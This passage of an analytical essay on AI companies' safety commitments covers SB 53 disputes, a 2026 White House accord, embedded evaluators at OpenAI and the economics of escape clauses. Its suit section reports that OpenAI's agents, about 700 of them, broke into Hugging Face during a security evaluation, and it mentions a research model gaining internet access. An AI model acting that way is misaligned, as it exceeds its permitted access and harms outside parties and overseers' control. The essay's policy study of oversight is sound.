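Neither California nor the EU appears to have announced a penalty under these rules. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. The accusation is unproven, but the dispute shows how vague wording in a company's framework can protect it from a law that requires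 it to follow that framework.

A company can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law covers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to address the Californian and European rules, but said that its older Preparedness Framework included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If a court treated only the newer document as the framework under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise that appeared only in the older one without risking the law's penalty.

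### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The administration calls it an accord on "Super Intelligence", its term for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

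The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on December 3, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
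| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

The last item is a target rather than a commitment, because each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

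The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said boards would independently review the auditors' reports. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. If a company hires its auditor on December 31 and its board meets a month later, the board may have no report to review.

In principle, this arrangement could complete all four of Bovens's steps within the company, because an auditor can inform the board, which can question and dismiss the chief executive. But the deadlines don't require anyone to publish an audit, so the public will be able to check that a company has hired an auditor, though perhaps not what the auditor found. The White House could publicly criticize a company that missed a deadline, but it has set no penalty. The arrangement is still better than the 2023 commitments, which didn't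 provide for anyone to check whether companies kept them.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, recommended that such assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that they have a clear way to escalate concerns.

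On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

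*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the laboratory Transluce's access to OpenAI. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many records of past training and testing, and OpenAI's safety documentation. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and can ask for cuts to the public report. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused.

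In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessment groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

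Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the partners are credible and the work is valuable, but that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which it plausibly does, and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. If OpenAI still means to keep that pledge, the pilot is a first step. If not, the company has replaced it with a weaker commitment in about two months, without citing a failed forecast.

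Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and this restriction limits public accountability more than any other. Some of the most important risks may come from these models, since OpenAI's September pause began when a research model gained access to the internet. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some power to act on them and has asked for delays before, but the public will have to trust it to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

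An assessor with no power over a company can still have an effect by publishing its findings. In November, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR couldn't order Anthropic to do anything, but according to NPR, the report led to calls for new regulation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on the same day the company announced its assessors. Some of the facts are not seriously disputed. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, and METR found in its investigation that about 700 agents joined the attack.

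The state's central allegation, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that. Neither METR's findings about what the agents did nor OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" establishes that OpenAI broke the law.

Both sides could use Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model and so wasn't monitoring it. OpenAI could argue that it honestly failed to foresee the attack. California could answer that the question is what a careful company would have foreseen, and that a careful company would have monitored a model whose abilities it was still measuring.

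California's case is mainly about OpenAI's conduct, because the state is relying on unfair-competition and nuisance law and doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke a published promise. It is asking for civil penalties and for orders that would change how OpenAI operates. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. An order to change OpenAI's safeguards might cost the company much more than the penalties.

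### Does punishment make companies promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write "may" instead of "will". If it is punished for every revision, it also has a reason to keep a bad rule or hide that it has stopped following it. But people have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can drop whenever it becomes expensive.

The best evidence that punishment discourages promises comes from outside AI. In 1995 Congress made it harder to sue American companies over forecasts that turned out wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that the companies issued more sales and earnings forecasts in the year after the change. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued.

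There is also evidence that punishment makes people hide mistakes. In 2001 Denmark stopped punishing air traffic controllers who promptly reported their own errors, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. But the new rules also penalized controllers who failed to report, which probably accounts for some of the increase. The result also may not apply to AI companies, because misjudging a distance is very different from dropping a safety test to beat a rival.

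The evidence from AI companies is much weaker. Anthropic's complaint that heavy consequences discourage honest assessment is plausible, but the company made it while defending its decision to remove those consequences. It dropped its promise to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but its staff had been discussing such a change months before the governor signed the law. Meta added dozens of commitments in April 2026, when it could already be fined for breaking them.

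Google dropped its weapons pledge without any legal penalty, and Zhu's work on silent revisions suggests that companies often don't explain such changes properly. Voluntary promises have still had some effect, though less than they appeared to offer when the companies made them. Several companies hurried to publish frameworks before the Paris summit, and OpenAI brought in outside assessors, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

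The Danish rules suggest that a regulator can avoid much of this conflict by punishing concealment more heavily than error. SB 53 partly does this, since it lets companies revise their promises but penalizes them for failing to publish the revision. It will be hard to tell whether the law has made companies more cautious about what they promise, because it applied to all the large American developers from the same day, leaving no similar companies outside the law to compare them with.

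## Writing commitments that survive a wrong forecast

A company that writes a safety commitment will be tempted to drop it when it becomes expensive. The company may also have misjudged the future so badly that keeping the commitment does more harm than good. A strict rule helps the company resist the temptation, but it also limits the company's freedom to change course if its forecast was wrong. Economists have studied this conflict for about fifty years, mostly in governments and people trying to save.

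### Rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, the government should protect them with dams. People who know this will build, and the government will have to pay for the dams. A law against building would avoid that expense.

Their argument holds even if the government is informed, intelligent and well-meaning. Building the dams is the right decision once the houses are there, but the problem is that people expect it. Similarly, if engineers expect the automated chemist to go on sale whether or not its outside test is ready, they have little reason to hurry with the test. On launch day the company will have a finished product, waiting customers and no test, and releasing the product may look sensible.

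Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. They also wanted rules to be hard to change except in emergencies, and suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after a two-year delay.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) adds uncertainty about future needs. It considers someone who plans to save but will later be tempted to spend. Before then, she may learn of a good reason to spend, such as an illness. When she plans, she wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U(c) is the value of spending, W(k) is the value of saving, and θ measures how much she will need to spend. When the time comes, she maximizes θU(c) + βW(k) instead. The smaller β is, the stronger the temptation.

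If an outsider could verify θ, the saver could sign a contract that released her savings only when she really needed them. But only she knows θ, and when tempted to spend, she will exaggerate her need. Amador and colleagues find that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under some conditions it needs no other rule, and she can save any amount above the minimum. For an AI company, the closest equivalent is a minimum budget for safety research. Halac and Yared, who study limits on government spending, similarly note that no fiscal constitution can cover every contingency, so some discretion may be best.

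### A pause with an uncertain cost

Suppose the company with the automated chemist is deciding whether to promise a pause if its safeguards aren't ready. A pause would have a benefit of 10, in a unit everyone accepts. The harm it causes, such as a delay to useful medicines, could be 2, 8 or 14, and only the company will find out which. The company would also lose sales to its rivals. It would count this loss as 5 more units of harm, but the loss doesn't add to the overall harm because the rivals gain what the company loses.

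The company should pause if the true cost is 2 or 8, and continue if it is 14.

| True cost | Right choice | Loss from a rigid pause | Cost to the company | What the company would choose | Loss from free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pause | 0 | 7 | Pause | 0 |
| 8 | Pause | 0 | 13 | Continue | 2 |
| 14 | Continue | 4 | 19 | Continue | 0 |

When the company makes its promise, everyone expects these costs to have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 under a rigid pause and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under free choice, so the rigid pause looks better. But the actual probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which make the expected loss 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 under the rigid pause and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 under free choice. A board that trusted the forecast would have chosen the rigid pause, even though its expected loss is more than three times as large.

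An escape clause can avoid both mistakes. Suppose the company may skip the pause if it pays a penalty of 5. If the true cost is 8, pausing leaves the company 3 worse off, which is better than paying 5, so it pauses. If the true cost is 14, pausing leaves it 9 worse off, so it pays the penalty and skips the pause. Any penalty between 3 and 9 leads to the right choice at all three costs. This range doesn't depend on the probabilities, so the clause works even if the forecast was badly wrong.

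However, the clause depends on an estimate of the company's bias. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar product, and the bias is 12 instead of 5. At a true cost of 8, pausing now leaves the company 10 worse off, so it would rather pay the penalty of 5, and the clause fails. The penalty would have to be between 10 and 16 to work.

| Arrangement | Loss if the forecast is right | Actual loss |
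|---|---|---|
| Rigid pause | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Free choice, bias of 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Penalty of 5, bias of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Free choice, bias of 12 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Penalty of 5, bias of 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even the failed clause is much better than no clause. Without a clause, a company with a bias of 12 would never pause, even at a true cost of 2. The rigid pause also beats free choice in both columns when the bias is 12, so a wrong forecast is a weaker argument for discretion when the company is under heavy pressure. The ideal penalty equals the bias, because the two then cancel and the company compares the true cost with 10. But a company's bias is hard to estimate from outside, and it may change quickly when a rival releases a new model.

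### Who receives the penalty

In these figures, the penalty is a transfer. Someone else receives what the company pays, so society as a whole loses nothing. If the company had to waste the 5 instead, for example by leaving useful machines idle, that would count as a loss. With a bias of 5, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 under the forecast and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in fact. A rigid pause would have been better in both cases.

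Amador and colleagues exclude transfers from their model, so any penalty is wasted, which they call "money burning". They found that money burning could be part of the best arrangement with three possible states but not with two. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that money burning can help even with two states, and that it can fall on the person who most needs the money. The pause example works the same way. A wasted penalty of 3.1 is just enough to make the company choose correctly, and the company pays it only when the true cost is 14. Under the forecast, the expected loss is 0.31, less than for either the rigid pause or free choice. But the actual loss is 1.55, and free choice would have lost only 0.6.

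A fine that pays for independent safety research is close to a pure transfer. Bad publicity is only partly a transfer. If customers switch to a rival, the rival gains what the company loses, but if the public stops believing safety promises altogether, nobody gains.

### The governor's letter

Since 1997, Britain has used a public explanation as a penalty for missing its inflation target. The government sets the target, now 2%, for the Bank of England. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below it, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the chancellor, the finance minister. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, the governor has to explain why inflation missed the target, what the Bank is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to target, and how the Bank has traded off inflation against economic output. If inflation is still outside the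 range three months later, the governor has to write again.

The letters have become routine. In an opinion article for the IEA (2017), a free-market research institute, the economist Andrew Lilico noted that no governor had to write one in almost the first ten years. Governors wrote 22 over the next ten, and none led the chancellor to criticize the Bank or dismiss anyone. More recently, the chancellor replied in September 2025 to a letter about inflation of 3.8% (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2025). The governor, Bailey (2025), wrote about inflation of 3.2% that December, and the chancellor's reply in April 2026 was about inflation of 3.3% (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026).

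Lilico concludes that the system collapsed as soon as it was needed, pointing out that the Bank didn't raise interest rates once in 2011, although inflation reached 5%. But a chancellor who accepts the Bank's explanation isn't necessarily neglecting her job. The April 2026 reply mentions energy costs from the Iran war, which the Bank could hardly have prevented. Forcing inflation back to 2% at once might also have damaged the economy unnecessarily. A good escape clause lets the Bank miss the target in such cases.

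The evidence on public trust is mixed too. ForexLive's *BOE Quarterly Bulletin Study* reports that the Bank's research in 2011 found long-term inflation expectations reasonably stable, despite the repeated misses. Public confidence in the Bank fell to a record low after inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UK lawmakers urge 5-yearly BOE review after inflation errors*. UK Parliament's *Reforms needed to improve the Bank of England's performance and accountability* records a House of Lords committee's finding that scrutiny of the Bank had not kept up with its growing powers. The letters evidently explain the misses regularly, but they are probably a very small penalty that shrinks with repetition, since the twenty-second letter was less newsworthy than the first.

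An AI company that promised to write such letters would still lack two important parts of the British system. The Office for National Statistics measures inflation, so the Bank can't decide for itself whether it has missed the target. The Bank also can't respond to a miss by changing the target to 4%, because the government sets the target.

### Replacing dates and naming assumptions

Tying a commitment to a condition instead of a date can remove the need to forecast when a capability will arrive. OpenAI based its Superalignment pledge on the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount became a smaller share of its total computing power as the company grew. If the share had depended on what OpenAI's models could do, it could have risen as the models became more dangerous.

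For example, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, proposes that companies spend a quarter of their computing power on safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Under the old rule of thumb that ptd uses, every 5 points double the length of the tasks a model can do, so a model at 205 could do tasks about 150 times as long as GPT-6 Astra can. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs.

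ptd concedes that the calculations are very rough and that 25% wouldn't be enough. The proposal would also need a new supporting assumption, that a general score tracks danger well enough to set a budget by. And 205 may be rather late, since ptd cites an estimate that AI will surpass top human experts at about 210.

Dates are still better than conditions for work that a company can finish whenever it chooses. xAI promised to publish a revised safety framework by May 10, 2025, and because the promise included a date, outsiders could tell that xAI had missed the deadline.

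Most conditions depend on further assumptions, and a company can list these assumptions and say what it will do if each one fails. Anthropic's promise to pause relied on thresholds being clear and on governments taking an interest. In 2023 the company could have added that if governments had not acted by the time its models needed the higher safeguards, it would replace the promise with public risk reports and board approval, which is roughly what it did in 2026. People who joined because of the promise would then have known how it might end. This would also have partly answered Karnofsky's argument that a company should promise only what it can achieve, because the fallback would have been achievable.

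Google would probably have dropped its weapons pledge even if it had listed the assumptions behind it in 2018. If that list had not included international calm, critics would have had a better argument in 2025, but still no way to make Google keep the pledge.

### Arriving early or late

A commitment should also include provisions for the technology arriving well before or well after the expected date. Tesla's customers needed one for late arrival. A promise in October 2016 to refund the price of the self-driving option if the software wasn't finished by the end of 2018 would have given each buyer a remedy. It would also have given Tesla a reason to set more cautious dates, since missing a deadline would have cost it money.

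Safety promises more often need a provision for AI capabilities that arrive earlier than forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since roughly that summer. Anthropic's large security goal, due in July 2027, has no such provision. Anthropic could promise that if its systems can automate the work of top research teams before then, it will run them only on isolated computers until the security work is finished.

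Neither provision would have rescued machine translation in the 1960s, because the American government already had enough translators.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can maintain some safeguards by itself, but others work only if every developer adopts them. If one promise covers both kinds, a rival's conduct can become an excuse for dropping all of it. The escape clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy allowed this in principle. If Anthropic had separated the two kinds in 2023, it could have decided not to pause alone and still kept its promises about staffing, testing and board approval. But this separation would not have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team get its chips, since OpenAI didn't need any rival's cooperation to provide them.

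Amodei now makes this separation in his November essay, which has one section on proposed legislation and another on what Anthropic is doing voluntarily. He also makes a unilateral promise in passing. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The condition in this if-then commitment is the company's own opinion, so Anthropic could keep the commitment even while outsiders thought it should have stopped long ago.

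Lifland mainly disagrees about how many countries a collective promise has to cover. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China. If he is right, a law that bound every American company would still depend on an assumption about China.

On November 30, OpenAI proposed capability limits that all developers would share and that could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that without shared limits, careful developers would fall behind their rivals. They said OpenAI's own September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

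The proposal sets a condition instead of a date, and it openly calls for collective action. But it doesn't specify who would check that developers were following the rules, or what would happen to one that wasn't. A limit can evolve and still be a limit, as a speed limit does when it rises because a road has improved, provided that drivers don't set it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, was therefore too harsh on the idea when he called OpenAI's article "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". OpenAI accepts that developers shouldn't set their own limit, since it says that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but it hasn't proposed a body to make the decision.

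Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and called this a commitment that every leading developer should be willing to make. As worded, it is a preference between two outcomes, and a rival could not rely on it without knowing what OpenAI would refuse to do and what evidence would lead it to refuse.

### Escape clauses, judges and defaults

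The pause example suggests that a company should be able to break a promise, but only if it does so publicly and accepts a penalty. The penalty has to be large compared with the pressure on the company. California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably far too small for the largest developers. But if the penalty is too large, the promise becomes rigid, because no company will break it even when it should.

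Such a clause would have strengthened Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. When OpenAI's pilot gave them less access, the company would have had to announce the shortfall and perhaps pay for additional outside research. A larger penalty would not have changed OpenAI's conduct over Astra in August, because the company already had an escape clause and chose not to use it.

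An outside judge can reduce the need for penalties. In the savings model, the problem arises only because nobody else can verify what the saver knows. If an outsider could verify the true cost of a pause, the company could promise to pause whenever the cost was below 10. For OpenAI's "research intern", an outside group could have set a success rate in the spring of 2026 and tested the system in September. OpenAI might well have passed, and people would have had a better reason to believe that it had met its goal.

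A judge would have helped Anthropic much less with its biology threshold, because the evidence was ambiguous to everybody. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, raises this objection to proposals that auditors decide whether a company's safety argument is convincing. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling argument that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgment, under strong pressure to let development continue. Companies would probably carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

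This is a serious objection to asking auditors whether a model is safe, but a weaker one to asking whether a company ran the tests it promised or how many chips its safety team received. A commitment that uses an outside judge should therefore depend on questions like the last two as far as possible. Westover also warns that a rule which applies only to dangerous models may apply too late. That is a reason to set a condition that takes effect well before a model becomes dangerous, whoever judges it.

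Sometimes no decision is made, because the judge is late or the company lets a deadline pass without saying anything. If a stricter rule applies by default in these cases, the company loses something by delaying. For example, if xAI had promised to release no new flagship model until it had published its revised framework, it would have had to hold back Grok 4 in July 2025 or finish the framework before August 20. The default made no difference to Anthropic's biological safeguards in May 2025, because Anthropic had already chosen to treat an uncertain case as if its model had crossed the threshold.

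The default when a decision is late should sometimes be a partial restriction rather than a complete pause. If evaluators often need three extra months, stopping all work each time would set a company back a great deal over a procedural delay. Limiting the model to internal testing or a few approved customers would be less disruptive and still give the company a reason to get the decision made.

### Who controls the wording

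A marked-up record of every edit would have revealed that Meta replaced its framework with a narrower one in March 2025 under the same version number. It would have made little difference when Anthropic dropped its pause, because Anthropic announced that decision and defended it at length.

The record has to include the old texts as well as a list of changes. Zhu found that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main safety policy, has a changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them. Anthropic's roadmap archive is better because it keeps the original wording of each goal, including Anthropic's statement that it had "moderate confidence" its automated search for jailbreaks would succeed. A company that keeps such statements can later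 check whether its confidence was too high or too low.

A company can still change the promise itself. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that it will update the document as its processes and legal requirements change. A critic can reasonably object that no wording binds an organization that controls its own amendments. In the pause example, a company that can delete its promise overnight faces no penalty for escaping it, so it is free to choose whether to keep it.

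The objection is right about the wording, but a company that amends a promise usually faces consequences. Anthropic, for example, drew public criticism when it dropped its commitment to pause. These consequences are unpredictable, though, and a company can avoid many of them by making the change quietly. A promise is more dependable if someone else has to agree to changes, or if changes take a long time.

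It matters who has to agree to a change. The Bank of England cannot change its target without the government, which answers to voters. Microsoft and OpenAI each needed the other's consent to remove their clause on artificial general intelligence, but neither represented the public. An attorney general or a safety charity would be a better choice than a business partner, although either could be too cautious or too friendly with the company.

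Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay doesn't require a second party, but two years is a long time in AI. If it applied to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the revision OpenAI announced in August 2026 could not take effect until August 2028. In the meantime, the company would have to rely on thresholds it has already called insufficient. A better rule would let a company strengthen a promise immediately but make it wait before weakening one. Many edits do both, so the rule could treat a mixed edit as a weakening, as Zhu did when coding them.

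### A redraft

Instead of promising its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", OpenAI could have written this:

> Each quarter, OpenAI will devote to superintelligence alignment 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 5, 2023, until outside reviewers judge the problem solved. If its models match its alignment researchers before then, the share becomes 20% of all its computing power. If it loses capacity, the amount falls in proportion. This commitment applies whatever rivals do. An outside auditor will publish the figures, and an unreported quarter counts as zero. OpenAI may fall short only if its board publicly explains why and it buys independent safety researchers the missing computing power at customer prices. OpenAI will publish any change that weakens this commitment, with the edits marked, a year before it takes effect.

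In the earlier example, OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023. The redraft would give the team 2,000 chips every quarter, which settles the argument about what 20% meant. If the team received only 500, OpenAI would have to rent 1,500 for other researchers. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $6.6 million a quarter.

OpenAI might still prefer to pay the penalty. Before a major launch, each chip could be worth $10 an hour to the company, and the penalty would be too small to change its decision, just as a penalty of 5 was too small for a bias of 12. But because the payment is a transfer, outside safety researchers would have the 1,500 chips that OpenAI's own team had lost. They would be a poor substitute for that team on some of the work, since they probably couldn't study OpenAI's unreleased models.

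If OpenAI had been required to give a year's notice of any change to its promise, an edit published when it disbanded the team in May 2024 would not have taken effect until May 2025. OpenAI could also have put the same words in a contract with the independent researchers, who could then have sued for the computing they were owed if the company ignored the promise.
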